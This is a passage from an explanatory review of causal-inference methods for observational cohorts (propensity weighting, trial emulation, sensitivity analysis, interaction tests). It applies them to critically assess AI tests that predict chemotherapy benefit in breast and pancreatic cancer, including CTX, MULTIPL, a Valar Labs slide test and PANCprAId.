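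Cohorts are most informative when similar patients get different treatments for reasons unrelated to their prognosis. One such reason is cost, which Vollenweider and colleagues say can decide treatment in low-income settings. A woman who goes without chemotherapy because she can't afford it can fairly be compared with a similar woman who gets it, as long as poverty doesn't affect her chance of relapse in other ways.

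### When a cohort can replace a trial

Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues (2026), in *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction*, set out the conditions under which their cohort results would show cause and effect. Their paper describes CTX, an AI test that estimates how much chemotherapy would lower a breast cancer patient's risk of recurrence. Three of the conditions apply to any comparison of treatments in a cohort:

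- The recorded outcome is the result of the treatment on the record (consistency). "Chemotherapy" therefore has to mean roughly the same thing for everyone.
- Among patients who match on the measured features, the choice of treatment has no link to how they would have fared on either option (ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding).
- Every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment (positivity, or overlap).

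The other two concern patients whose follow-up ends early. These patients must be no more likely to relapse than similar patients who stay in the study, and some patients in every group must stay for the full five years.

If all five hold, a cohort gives the same answer on average as a randomised trial in the same patients, and a large cohort gives it more precisely than a small trial. Researchers can check positivity by looking for kinds of patient who all had the same treatment, but they can't check ignorability because it concerns features that nobody recorded.

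### Emulating a trial

In trial emulation, an approach that the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins did much to popularise, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then follow it as closely as the records allow. This can avoid many errors of timing and eligibility. For chemotherapy after breast surgery, the protocol would say which women are eligible, how soon after surgery chemotherapy has to start, what the other women receive, when follow-up begins and which outcome counts. Eligibility can depend only on what doctors knew at the start, so researchers can't require that a woman completed all cycles of chemotherapy.

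A woman who relapses before her chemotherapy could have started fits both arms of such a protocol. One solution is to copy every patient, put one copy in each arm, and drop a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that arm's protocol. In the earlier example of a useless drug that took three months to start, 100 of 1,000 high-risk patients died during the wait. Copying counts those deaths in both arms. At three months the researchers drop the copies that no longer fit, which leaves 450 in each arm, and count each remaining copy twice to make up for the dropped ones. A fifth of them die later. Both arms end with 100 + 180 = 280 deaths per 1,000, so the drug no longer appears to help.

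In the evaluation of CTX, follow-up starts at diagnosis. Chemotherapy usually begins within a few months, and the kind of cancer CTX is for seldom returns that soon, so the delay probably distorts the comparison only slightly. Confounding by indication is the larger concern, and trial emulation doesn't remove it.

### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

Inverse propensity weighting is one way to adjust for doctors' choices about whom to treat. The propensity is a patient's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given the measured features. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the propensity, and each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by (1 − propensity). A patient who received an unusual treatment for someone like her counts for more because she represents similar patients who received the usual one.

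In the previous section's invented example of high-risk patients, the drug had no effect, but doctors gave it to 80% of the fit patients and 20% of the frail ones.

| High-risk patients | Number | Chance of the treatment they got | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, treated | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 100 |
| Frail, treated | 100 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Fit, untreated | 100 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 100 |
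| Frail, untreated | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 200 |

After weighting, 300 of 1,000 treated patients and 300 of 1,000 untreated patients die, so the drug correctly appears to have no effect on deaths. If the records had not included fitness, the estimated propensity would have been 50% for everyone and every weight would have been 2. The adjustment would then have left the false benefit unchanged, with deaths at 24% among treated patients and 36% among untreated patients.

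Researchers usually check the weights with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages on a feature divided by the feature's typical spread. In this example, the standardised difference in fitness is 1.5 before weighting and 0 afterwards. The check covers only the features in the records.

Weighting also becomes unstable when overlap is poor. If only 5 of the 500 fit patients had gone without the drug, each of the 5 would have had a weight of 100, and one extra death among them would have raised the untreated group's death rate by 10 percentage points. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent such swings, but this leaves some of the imbalance.

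### How CTX computes a predicted benefit

CTX is for women with early breast cancer whose tumours have hormone receptors but not high levels of HER2, a growth-signal receptor. About 70% of breast cancers are of this type. After surgery these women take endocrine therapy, which blocks the effect of hormones on any remaining cancer, and the hard decision is whether to add chemotherapy. To help decide, many doctors use Oncotype DX, a laboratory test that measures 21 genes in the tumour and gives a recurrence score. Ataraxis AI, the New York company that developed CTX, announced the product in March 2026, some months before the paper appeared.

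Biswas and colleagues used 17 cohorts from ten countries. They developed the model on 12 of them (9,141 patients) and evaluated it on the other five (1,994 patients), which guards against the hospital-recognition problem. In every cohort, doctors and patients decided whether to use chemotherapy, and 47.4% of the development patients and 40.7% of the evaluation patients received it.

The model takes a slide and a few clinical facts as inputs. Software divides the slide image into small square patches, and a foundation model called Falcon, which the company had trained on over two billion unlabelled patches, turns each patch into 1,536 numbers. Another layer of the network learns how much weight to give each patch and combines them into one summary of the slide. A separate branch processes age, tumour and lymph node stage, receptor status, tumour type and an "AI genomic risk" score. An auxiliary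 model, trained to approximate a 21-gene score like Oncotype DX's, computes the AI genomic risk score from the slide and clinical data. The network then merges the two branches into a single set of numbers, called the representation.

From here CTX follows the counterfactual regression network design, which Uri Shalit, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag developed in 2016 and 2017. The representation feeds two output heads, small networks that each predict recurrence under one treatment. Training updates each head only with data from patients who received that treatment. For each new patient, CTX runs both heads and subtracts one prediction from the other.

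Each head divides follow-up into a few intervals and estimates the chance of recurrence in each, among patients who reached that interval without a recurrence. Multiplying the chances of staying recurrence-free in each interval gives the chance of staying recurrence-free for five years. Suppose there were three intervals before the five-year mark, and the endocrine-therapy head gave recurrence chances of 2%, 2% and 3%. The five-year chance would be 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 93.2%. If the chemotherapy head gave 1%, 2% and 2%, it would be 95.1%. The predicted benefit of chemotherapy, which Biswas and colleagues call CTX-τ, would be the difference, 1.9 percentage points.

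That patient would fall just short of the "high-benefit" label, which starts at 2 points. The researchers set the cut-off between the 1 point that patients in a survey thought would justify chemotherapy and the 3 to 5 points that a panel of oncologists wanted before recommending it.

A head that has seen only treated patients may forecast badly for the kind of patient who rarely gets treated. To reduce this problem, the training objective includes a penalty on the difference between the representations of the two treatment groups (the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions). In simplified form, training minimises

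(1 − w) × (error in forecasting the outcomes that happened) + w × (difference between the treatment groups)

plus a term that discourages needlessly complicated networks. The weight w starts at zero and rises during training.

The penalty can also do harm. In the invented high-risk group, treated and untreated patients differ only in fitness, so a network could minimize the penalty by discarding fitness. Its two heads would then predict a 24% risk of death with the drug and a 36% risk without it for every patient in the group, a benefit of 12 points from a useless drug. Training the network to reduce its forecasting error works against this, because fitness helps to forecast death. The right value of w depends on the balance between these two effects, which a developer can't measure directly without the counterfactual outcomes.

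Biswas and colleagues chose w by searching values from 0 to 0.99, together with the network's other settings. They kept the versions that best ranked patients by recurrence under the treatment each had received, and they calibrated the forecasts on the same kind of outcome. Neither step checks whether the estimates of benefit are accurate, a problem that Vollenweider and colleagues exposed in cell-line experiments.

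The comparison in training was also broader than the one doctors face. About a quarter of the development patients had no endocrine therapy, and some had tumours without hormone receptors, because the researchers wanted to train the model on the full range of early breast cancer. The heads therefore learned something closer to a comparison of chemotherapy with no chemotherapy than to the decision CTX is meant to inform. The evaluation set contains only patients for whom the test is intended.

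### Results in the evaluation cohorts

As a prognostic test, CTX did reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.711 for recurrence within five years and well-calibrated forecasts for the treatment each patient received. This calibration does not show that the predicted differences in risk between treatments are accurate, because one head's forecasts could be too high for patients who did not receive its treatment.

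In the high-benefit group, the weighted hazard ratio for recurrence was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88) for women who had chemotherapy compared with those on endocrine therapy alone. In the low-benefit group it was 1.40 (0.77 to 2.57). The p-value for the interaction was 8.11 × 10⁻⁵. The interaction is on the relative scale, so it is a stronger finding than a difference in percentage points.

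The evidence is weaker than it appears from the published p-value. Only 182 of the 1,994 women had a recurrence, and about a tenth of the women were in the high-benefit group. The confidence interval around 0.42 is about as wide as one from a trial with 28 recurrences. Because the two groups contain different women, their intervals also give a rough check on the interaction, with a p-value of about 0.01. The published analysis fits both groups in one model, which can change the p-value, but a drop from 0.01 to 0.00008 is surprisingly large.

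Biswas and colleagues ran several versions of the interaction test:

| Score | Adjustment | Interaction p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CTX, high or low benefit | Weighting | 0.00008 |
| CTX, high or low benefit | Regression on age, stage, grade and tumour type | 0.002 |
| CTX, continuous score | Weighting | 0.000002 |
| Clinical inputs only | Weighting | 0.0004 |
| Slide only | Weighting | 0.008 |
| CTX, in 983 women with an Oncotype DX score | Weighting | 0.001 |
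| Oncotype DX, in the same 983 women | Weighting | 0.025 |

The clinical-only score interacts with chemotherapy almost as strongly as the full model. The clinical-only score includes the AI genomic risk score, which comes partly from the slide, so this result doesn't fully isolate what the clinical facts contribute. Adding the slide-only score improved the fit (p = 0.01, likelihood ratio test), but the ordinary form of that test treats weighted patients as real ones and so tends to overstate the evidence.

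CTX had a smaller p-value than Oncotype DX in the same women, but this does not show that CTX predicts benefit better. Comparing the two scores would require a confidence interval for the difference in how well they predict benefit.

CTX's predicted benefit had a correlation of 0.72 with its predicted risk, so risk accounts for about half of the variation in predicted benefit (0.72² = 0.52). Some correlation is inevitable because CTX expresses benefit in percentage points. The predicted risk is for whichever treatment each woman received, so it mixes risks under two treatments, which may lower the correlation. Predicted benefit had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Oncotype DX score.

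The researchers also applied the breast cancer model, unchanged, to other cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its risk forecasts were associated with survival in 11 of 16 cancer types. Its benefit predictions put the two groups in the right order in 8 of 14, where guessing would average 7. These predictions were right in five of the seven cancers usually treated with similar drugs, and guessing would do at least that well about 23% of the time. The model's risk forecasts therefore transferred to other cancers much more clearly than its benefit predictions.

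Genes for cell division and DNA repair were more active in high-benefit tumours, which is plausible because chemotherapy mainly kills dividing cells. Fast-dividing tumours are also more likely to return, so this finding fits a prognostic test as well as a predictive one.

### Whether doctors' choices could explain the result

Biswas and colleagues estimated the propensities from 16 recorded features, including age, tumour size, lymph nodes, grade, race, cohort and two gene-test results. Their propensity model separated treated from untreated women with an AUROC of 0.925. The AUROC would be about 0.5 in a balanced randomised trial, and it is 0.80 in the invented cohort, where 80% of fit and 20% of frail patients had the drug. Overlap between the treatment groups was therefore limited, and the researchers capped the weights at 10. With the cap, a woman who had a 2% chance of the treatment she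 received counted as 10 patients instead of 50.

Weighting lowered the average standardised difference between the treatment groups from 0.376 to 0.125. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a conventional limit of 0.20, but many statisticians use 0.10 and apply it to each feature separately. The largest difference fell from 1.036 to 0.281, which is above both limits. If half of the women had a feature that doubles the risk of recurrence, a difference of 0.281 would mean that 57% of one treatment group had it and 43% of the other. At the cohort's overall five-year recurrence rate of 6.3%, this would produce a false effect of about 0.6 percentage points, about twice the estimated average benefit of chemotherapy in the evaluation set (0.30 points).

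The hazard ratio of 1.40 in the low-benefit group is another reason for caution. Among women with Oncotype DX scores below 26, chemotherapy also appeared to increase five-year recurrences, by 1.06 percentage points. Large randomised trials have found that most women with low scores do about as well without chemotherapy, but they have not found that chemotherapy causes recurrences. Chance could explain both apparent harms. So could doctors giving chemotherapy to women with mild-looking cancers because of other concerns that the database didn't record.

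The best defence of the CTX result is that if this leftover confounding were equally strong in both groups, it would cancel out of the interaction, and chemotherapy's true effect in the high-benefit group would be even larger than the estimate. But selection could easily differ between the groups, as it did in the invented cohort. High-risk women who go without chemotherapy have often refused it, and they may also be more likely to stop their endocrine tablets early. Chemotherapy would then look better than it is in that group, and a purely prognostic score would show an interaction like the one CTX shows.

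The 16 features don't include other illnesses, general fitness, the patient's wishes or whether she kept taking endocrine therapy. Missing data also weaken the features that are included. Of the 1,994 women, 1,011 had no Oncotype DX score, including everyone in two of the five cohorts. Fitness should matter less here than in the invented example, since the outcome is recurrence rather than death. But the analysis stops following a woman when she dies, which assumes that women who died were no more likely to relapse than similar women who lived.

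The propensity model also left out the slide. The omission may do little harm, because oncologists don't see the numbers that CTX computes. But a pathologist sees the slide and may report a worrying feature that affects the treatment decision and isn't among the 16 features. CTX could detect the same feature, and the weights would not correct for the resulting confounding.

One cohort may strongly influence the result. UNIRAD, a randomised trial of a different drug, supplied 362 women, nearly all with cancer in their lymph nodes. They make up 18% of the evaluation patients but 31% of the recurrences. Only 72 of them did not have chemotherapy, so the estimates for high-risk patients may depend heavily on those 72.

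Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude confounding by unmeasured factors, and that CTX doesn't distinguish between chemotherapy drugs, doses or schedules. They registered no analysis plan. They didn't use the evaluation cohorts for training, but they could see them while deciding how to analyse them. Fourteen of the 34 authors hold equity in Ataraxis AI. None of this shows that anyone chose a favourable analysis, but a plan that fixed the cut-off, the weights and the main test beforehand would have removed the doubt.

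### Treating 10.5% of patients instead of 40.7%

In the evaluation set, 40.7% of women had chemotherapy, and 93.7% were free of recurrence at five years. Biswas and colleagues estimate that doctors could have achieved the same result by giving chemotherapy only to the 10.5% with the highest predicted benefit. The abstract describes this as a 30% reduction in chemotherapy, meaning 30 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 74%.

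To estimate the result of treating the top 10%, for example, the researchers took the women in that group who had received chemotherapy and the women outside it who had received endocrine therapy alone, and weighted them to represent the whole cohort. They repeated this in steps of 10 percentage points and drew straight lines between the results. The 10.5% is where the line crosses the observed recurrence-free rate. The curve comes from weighted patients and the observed rate from unweighted ones, so any bias left in the weights directly biases the comparison.

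The comparison is also easy to pass, because chemotherapy appeared to help so little on average. With an average benefit of 0.30 percentage points, giving chemotherapy to a randomly chosen 10.5% of women instead of 40.7% would cause about 0.09 more recurrences per 100 women. The sampling error on the observed recurrence rate is several times larger, at about half a percentage point. The estimate of 10.5% is therefore very uncertain, and Biswas and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. A more demanding comparison would compare CTX with another rule, such as treating the women with the highest Oncotype DX scores.

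### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can't see an unmeasured confounder, but they can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose a hidden feature is A times as common in one treatment group as in the other and multiplies the risk of the outcome by B. The most it can distort the ratio of the two groups' risks is

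A × B / (A + B − 1)

In the invented high-risk group, frailty was four times as common among the untreated and doubled the risk of death, so it could distort the risk ratio by a factor of up to 8/5, or 1.6. The drug's false effect was a risk ratio of 1.5 (36% to 24%), so frailty alone was enough to produce it.

A common summary is the E-value, the minimum strength of association a hidden feature would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away an observed effect. For a ratio R above 1, it is R + √(R × (R − 1)). For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal. Biswas and colleagues report no such analysis, but recurrence is uncommon enough for their hazard ratios to approximate risk ratios, which allows a rough calculation. The hazard ratio of 0.42 in the high-benefit group has an E-value of about 4.2, and the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.88, has an E-value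 of about 1.5. A hidden feature that was 1.5 times as common among women who skipped chemotherapy and raised the risk of recurrence by half could therefore be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

The interaction is harder to explain away completely. The hazard ratio in the high-benefit group is 0.30 times the one in the low-benefit group. If the treatment effect were really the same in both groups, a hidden feature that distorted only one group would need a strength of about 6 to create that gap. If it distorted the two groups in opposite directions, a strength of about 3 would be enough. It would be surprising to find a single feature that strong beyond stage, lymph nodes and grade, but several weaker ones could plausibly create the gap together, with some help from chance.

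Analysts can also leave out a measured feature, such as lymph node stage, and see how far the estimate moves. This suggests roughly how much a missing feature of similar importance could change it. Another check is to look at an outcome that chemotherapy should not improve, such as death from heart disease. If women who had chemotherapy died less often of heart disease, they were probably healthier to begin with.

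Some unmeasured confounding is nearly always present. A sensitivity analysis cannot show whether a hidden confounder exists, but doctors can at least use it to discuss whether there is enough confounding to change the result. It assumes that the rest of the analysis is sound, so it would not reveal poor overlap or a cut-off chosen after seeing the data.

### Trying CTX in a randomised trial

Random allocation would settle most of these doubts. Biswas and colleagues refer to a companion study that applies CTX to TAILORx, a trial that randomly assigned women with mid-range Oncotype DX scores to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy. According to the companion study's title, the model identifies chemotherapy benefit in these patients. Biswas and colleagues report none of that study's results, and their reference list has a placeholder in place of the preprint's identifier.

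A clear interaction in TAILORx would be much stronger evidence than anything in the cohorts, but only for women like those it randomised, who had scores from 11 to 25 and no cancer in their lymph nodes. Of the 983 patients in the CTX evaluation set with a score, 613 were in that range, and about 40% of the whole set had cancer in the lymph nodes. The largest estimated benefit, 7.71 percentage points, was in women with scores of 26 or more, whom TAILORx did not randomise.

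Chemotherapy made little difference on average to the randomised women, which also limits the benefit CTX can find in the trial. If the average effect were exactly zero and CTX identified a tenth of the women, who gained 5 points, the other nine-tenths would have to lose an average of about 0.6 points. A small group could therefore benefit greatly, but a large group could do so only if chemotherapy harmed many of the others.

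Another AI study has used TAILORx. In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Gil Shamai and colleagues trained a model to estimate the Oncotype DX score from slides and clinical data, then validated it on 2,407 of the trial's patients. Chemotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.63 (0.46 to 0.86) in premenopausal women whom the model classed as high-risk, and 0.94 (0.78 to 1.12) in postmenopausal women whom it classed as low-risk. The trial assigned chemotherapy at random, so confounding by indication can't explain these figures. But the two groups differ in both menopausal status and AI result, so comparing them doesn't show which one matters. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would have to compare the effect of chemotherapy in high-risk and low-risk women of the same menopausal status.

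## Tests built on cohorts and then tried in randomised trials: chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer is one of the few diseases for which researchers have built treatment-selection tests on cohorts and then tried them on patients from randomised trials. When the cancer has spread, most patients live for less than a year even on combination chemotherapy, and doctors usually start with one of two combinations. One is FOLFIRINOX, which contains fluorouracil, irinotecan, oxaliplatin and folinic acid, which strengthens the fluorouracil. Doctors often give a modified version with lower doses. The other is gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, which is paclitaxel bound to the protein albumin.

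Each combination beat gemcitabine alone in its own trial. Median survival was 11.1 months in the FOLFIRINOX trial and 8.5 months in the nab-paclitaxel trial, so many doctors came to prefer FOLFIRINOX. But *Genomic Biomarkers for First-Line Treatment Selection in Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* points out that the FOLFIRINOX trial had enrolled younger and fitter people. US guidelines now list both combinations as preferred options. According to Khan and colleagues, doctors choose between them based on the patient's general condition, not the tumour's biology.

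This makes pancreatic cancer a good disease for checking cohort-built tests. Neither regimen is clearly better, so investigators can ethically assign patients to either one at random, and the cancer progresses so fast that a trial has most of its results within a year or two. A test could also matter a great deal to patients, because only about half are well enough for a second regimen after the first one fails, so a doctor often can't correct a wrong first choice.

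### COMPASS and PASS-01

The COMPASS investigators followed a cohort of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer who received either regimen, and sequenced their tumours. People usually call COMPASS a trial, but *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer*, a study that used its data, lists it as non-randomised.

In *PASS-01*, Knox, O'Kane and colleagues (2025) randomly allocated 160 patients at six North American centres to modified FOLFIRINOX or to gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, and took biopsies before treatment. They excluded people with inherited BRCA or PALB2 mutations, who tend to do well on platinum drugs such as oxaliplatin. Because funding limited the trial's size, they set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.3 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a trial of two equally good regimens would show a significant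 difference 30% of the time.

The median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died (progression-free survival) was 5.3 months on gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel and 4.0 months on FOLFIRINOX. Median overall survival was 9.7 and 8.5 months, respectively. The hazard ratio for death was 0.64 for the gemcitabine regimen relative to FOLFIRINOX (Knox and colleagues give the inverse, 1.57). In all treatment hazard ratios below, a value under 1 favours gemcitabine.

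Part of that advantage came from a chance difference between the arms. In the gemcitabine arm, 59% of patients had no limits on their daily activity, compared with 41% in the FOLFIRINOX arm. Random allocation can produce a difference of this size when each arm has only 80 patients. After Knox and colleagues adjusted for this difference and two other features, the hazard ratio for death moved from about 0.64 to 0.80.

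COMPASS and PASS-01 gave conflicting results on a marker that many researchers expected to guide the choice of chemotherapy. Pancreatic tumours fall into two types by gene activity, classical and basal-like. In COMPASS, patients with classical tumours seemed to live longer on FOLFIRINOX, and those with basal-like tumours seemed to benefit more from gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel. In PASS-01, patients with classical tumours lived longer on the gemcitabine regimen (median 13.9 months against 9.7), and those with basal-like tumours did about equally well on both.

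Fonseca de Jesus and Jácome (2026), in a commentary also called *PASS-01*, suggest small numbers, many uncorrected comparisons, and the exclusion of patients with BRCA or PALB2 mutations as possible explanations. Confounding by indication in COMPASS is another. A treatment-selection rule based on the cohort would have assigned most patients to the regimen that did worse in the randomised trial.

### MULTIPL in PASS-01

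MULTIPL is an AI test that combines clinical details, scanned slides, and the DNA and RNA sequences of a patient's tumour. A team that included investigators from both COMPASS and PASS-01 trained it on 268 COMPASS patients, then tried it in PASS-01 and posted the results as a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026), a news summary of the preprint, gives the main figures.

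MULTIPL was a better prognostic test than the other markers in the comparison, but its concordance index for survival was a modest 0.595 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.65). The index is the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies first had the worse forecast, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients in the high-risk group died at 1.62 times the rate of those in the low-risk group (1.13 to 2.33).

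The main question was whether any marker could identify patients who would go longer without progression on one regimen than on the other. None did so to a statistically significant degree. The markers also included PurIST, which sorts tumours into classical and basal-like types; hENT1, a protein that carries gemcitabine into cells; and HRDetect, a score for faulty DNA repair.

The figures for overall survival look more encouraging. Among patients for whom MULTIPL recommended gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, those who received it died at 0.47 times the rate of those on FOLFIRINOX (0.28 to 0.82, p = 0.007). Among patients for whom it recommended FOLFIRINOX, survival was the same on both regimens. These results alone do not establish that the test works for half of its recommendations.

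### Why one significant subgroup is not an interaction

That conclusion comes from comparing two p-values, when the question is whether two treatment effects differ. In PASS-01 the gemcitabine regimen did better overall, so it would tend to look better in almost any large group of patients, however chosen.

Suppose the regimen had a hazard ratio of 0.64 in every patient, and a coin toss for each patient split PASS-01 into two groups. The trial had 116 deaths, so each group would have about 58, and the regimen's advantage would reach p < 0.05 in any given group only about 40% of the time. In about 48% of such trials, the advantage would be significant in exactly one group, producing the "works in one group, not in the other" pattern by chance.

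The right method is to compare the two hazard ratios directly. PASS-01's tumour types provide an example with all the necessary figures. For overall survival, the hazard ratio was 0.56 in classical tumours (p = 0.047) and 0.88 in basal-like ones (p = 0.75), so one result was significant and the other was not. The calculation works on the logarithms of the hazard ratios:

- The logarithms differ by 0.46.
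- The standard error of each logarithm is the width of its confidence interval on the log scale divided by 3.92, which gives 0.30 and 0.43.
- The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.30² + 0.43², or about 0.53.
- The difference is 0.87 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.38.

A difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The difference was also in the opposite direction for progression-free survival, where the gemcitabine regimen's hazard ratio was 0.79 in classical tumours and 0.57 in basal-like ones. A real difference between the tumour types would probably not reverse between two such closely related outcomes.

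The same calculation can be done roughly for MULTIPL. If its two groups together had the trial's overall hazard ratio of 0.64, the ratio among patients steered to FOLFIRINOX must have been about 0.85. Comparing this with the other group's 0.47 gives an interaction p-value of about 0.12. This is weak evidence that the recommendations carry some information about survival, and the outcome used was not the team's main one.

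A 2025 conference abstract by Quan, Henault and colleagues, *External validation of a multimodal machine learning system to predict outcomes*, also reports a hazard ratio of 0.47 (0.28 to 0.78), which readers could easily confuse with this one. It compares the quarter of PASS-01 patients with the best MULTIPL scores to everyone else. Median survival was 13.9 months in the top quarter and 8.6 months in the rest. The abstract's hazard ratio is prognostic, because the comparison ignores which drugs the patients had. Quan and colleagues nevertheless hope that such models will "guide personalized treatment strategies".

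The 2025 version of MULTIPL was also unlikely to help choose a treatment, because it was trained to predict disease control. That outcome includes slow-growing tumours that would stay the same size on any regimen. The model predicted disease control with an AUROC of 0.733, better than PurIST.

### How little 160 patients can settle

MULTIPL's failure in PASS-01 does not prove that it has no predictive value. When the trial was analysed, 143 of the 160 patients had progressed or died. By the usual sample-size calculation, a trial with that many events, split evenly by treatment and by test result, has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is very large. The gemcitabine regimen would need a hazard ratio of about 0.63 in one test-result group and 1.6 in the other.

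If the true hazard ratios in the two groups were more moderate, at 0.84 and 1.2, a test that separated the groups would be useful to patients, but PASS-01 would detect the interaction only about 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,000 events, about seven times as many as PASS-01 had.

Tests that need RNA can be evaluated in even fewer patients, because many biopsies are too small. Knox and colleagues could assign a tumour type to 103 of the 140 patients who received their allocated treatment. Only 27 had basal-like tumours, 11 on the gemcitabine regimen and 16 on FOLFIRINOX. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered for such analyses and say they looked mainly at the size of the differences.

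### The Valar Labs slide test

A company's test for the same choice has much better reported results, but they come from patients whose treatment was not randomised. Valar Labs makes the test, which reads ordinary stained biopsy slides and labels each patient as better suited to gemcitabine-based chemotherapy or to fluoropyrimidine-based chemotherapy (the fluorouracil family, which includes FOLFIRINOX). Hendifar, Krishna and colleagues developed it on 178 patients from two US medical centres (*Development and Validation of a Computational Histology Artificial Intelligence–Powered Predictive Biomarker*, 2026). They looked for slide features linked to a difference between the two kinds of chemotherapy in the time until a patient started another treatment or died. This is closer to the clinical question than forecasting disease control.

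They then locked the test, which means that they fixed the model and its cut-off before trying it on new patients. The new patients were 299 people from COMPASS and from Know Your Tumor, a tumour-profiling service that a patient charity runs. The ASCO Post's *AI-Selected Biomarker Guides First-Line Treatment Selection in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* gives the hazard ratios for gemcitabine-based relative to fluoropyrimidine-based chemotherapy:

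| Test result | Patients | Next treatment or death | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemcitabine preferred | 126 | 0.6 (0.4 to 1.0) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Fluoropyrimidine preferred | 173 | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.5) |

Hendifar and colleagues ran an interaction test with propensity weighting, which gave p-values below 0.001 for time to next treatment or death and 0.005 for overall survival. A rough unweighted check from the rounded hazard ratios gives p-values of about 0.002 and 0.05, so the survival result depends more on the weighting.

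The ASCO Post's *Computational Histology Artificial Intelligence–Powered Biomarker for Selection of Chemotherapy* reports that 113 of the 173 patients whom the test matched to fluoropyrimidine-based chemotherapy received it (65%), and that 83 of the 126 matched to gemcitabine also received fluoropyrimidine-based chemotherapy (66%). The slide features that the test reads therefore seem to have had little influence on which drugs doctors chose, which slightly reduces the concern about confounding. However, equal percentages can still hide different mixtures of fit and frail patients.

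The test may also partly detect whether a slide came from COMPASS or Know Your Tumor, which could create a false interaction, as it could with slides from different hospitals. Using time to next treatment as the outcome adds some uncertainty, because it depends on when a doctor decides to switch drugs, and the doctors were not blinded to the first regimen.

Hendifar and colleagues' weighted analysis of the 299 COMPASS patients also bears on the dispute about tumour types, because it found no significant interaction between RNA subtype and treatment (p = 0.3). The pattern suggested by earlier COMPASS analyses may therefore have been partly an artefact of small or unadjusted comparisons. The test has at least outperformed RNA subtype, the older marker, in the same patients.

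Public descriptions of the study overstate the evidence. Cedars-Sinai's *New AI Tool Predicts Best Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (2026), a press release from the hospital where Hendifar works, describes samples from 25,000 pancreatic cancer patients and a check on "a large clinical trial". The journal abstract reports that the test was developed on 178 patients and validated in two groups that were not randomised. The press release also states that the tool needs further validation before clinical use, but Valar Labs already offers it to oncologists through an early-access programme. Valar Labs funded the study together with the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network and the University Health Network in Toronto. The company's co-founder and chief technology officer, Viswesh Krishna, is the corresponding author, and Hendifar has consulted for the company.

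An obvious next step is to try the test on slides from PASS-01. If the test's real effect on progression were as large as its published effect on the time to next treatment (0.6 against 1.5), PASS-01 would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting it, assuming that almost every patient has a usable slide. Jennifer Knox, who led PASS-01, is a co-author of the Valar Labs study.

### PANCprAId in PRODIGE-24

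PANCprAId is a slide test for choosing between modified FOLFIRINOX and gemcitabine alone in patients who have had the tumour removed and need chemotherapy to lower the chance of relapse. Beaufils and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Histology-Based Artificial Intelligence Biomarker to Predict Adjuvant Chemotherapy Benefit*, started with a cohort of 231 patients from several hospitals, of whom 177 had received gemcitabine and only 54 FOLFIRINOX. They trained one model on each group to forecast the time until relapse or death (disease-free survival). Comparing a patient's two forecasts gives an estimate of which regimen suits them better, much as comparing the outputs of CTX's two heads does.

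They then applied PANCprAId to slides from 313 patients in PRODIGE-24, a randomised trial of these two regimens. The interaction p-value was 0.003 for disease-free survival and 0.001 for death from the cancer. The ASCO Post's *AI Biomarker May Guide Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* breaks the result down:

| Test result | Share of patients | Median disease-free survival, gemcitabine | Median disease-free survival, FOLFIRINOX | Hazard ratio |
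|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX preferred | 85% | 11.1 months | 21.4 months | 2.00 (1.48 to 2.67) |
| Gemcitabine preferred | 15% | 33.5 months | 23.6 months | 0.48 (0.23 to 1.02) |

The effect was significant in the larger group but not in the smaller one (p = 0.09), as in PASS-01. Unlike in PASS-01, the interaction was significant, because the two hazard ratios differ by a factor of about four. The subgroup p-values alone would not distinguish PANCprAId's result from MULTIPL's.

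Most of the interaction comes from the patients on gemcitabine, whose outcomes were 33.5 and 11.1 months depending on the test result. Patients on FOLFIRINOX did about equally well whatever the result, at 23.6 and 21.4 months. PANCprAId therefore looks mainly like a marker of sensitivity to gemcitabine. This comparison is free of confounding by indication because the regimens were assigned at random. The training cohort was not free of it, but that matters less, because if the two models had learned only how doctors chose patients for each regimen, their combined score should have shown no interaction in the randomised patients.

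The result would change treatment for only 15% of patients, because FOLFIRINOX is already the standard after surgery and the other 85% would get it with or without the test. The evidence for switching the 15% to gemcitabine alone comes from about 47 people, and the confidence interval includes the possibility that gemcitabine is no better. Gemcitabine alone is easier to tolerate, though, so reliable evidence that it works as well would still help these patients.

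The Ligue contre le cancer, a French charity, and France's National Cancer Institute funded the work. Hendifar and colleagues state in their abstract that they locked both the model and the threshold, but Beaufils and colleagues don't state this in theirs. If they saw the trial's outcomes before choosing the threshold that defines the 15% group, the p-values would be too small.

### What separates the three results

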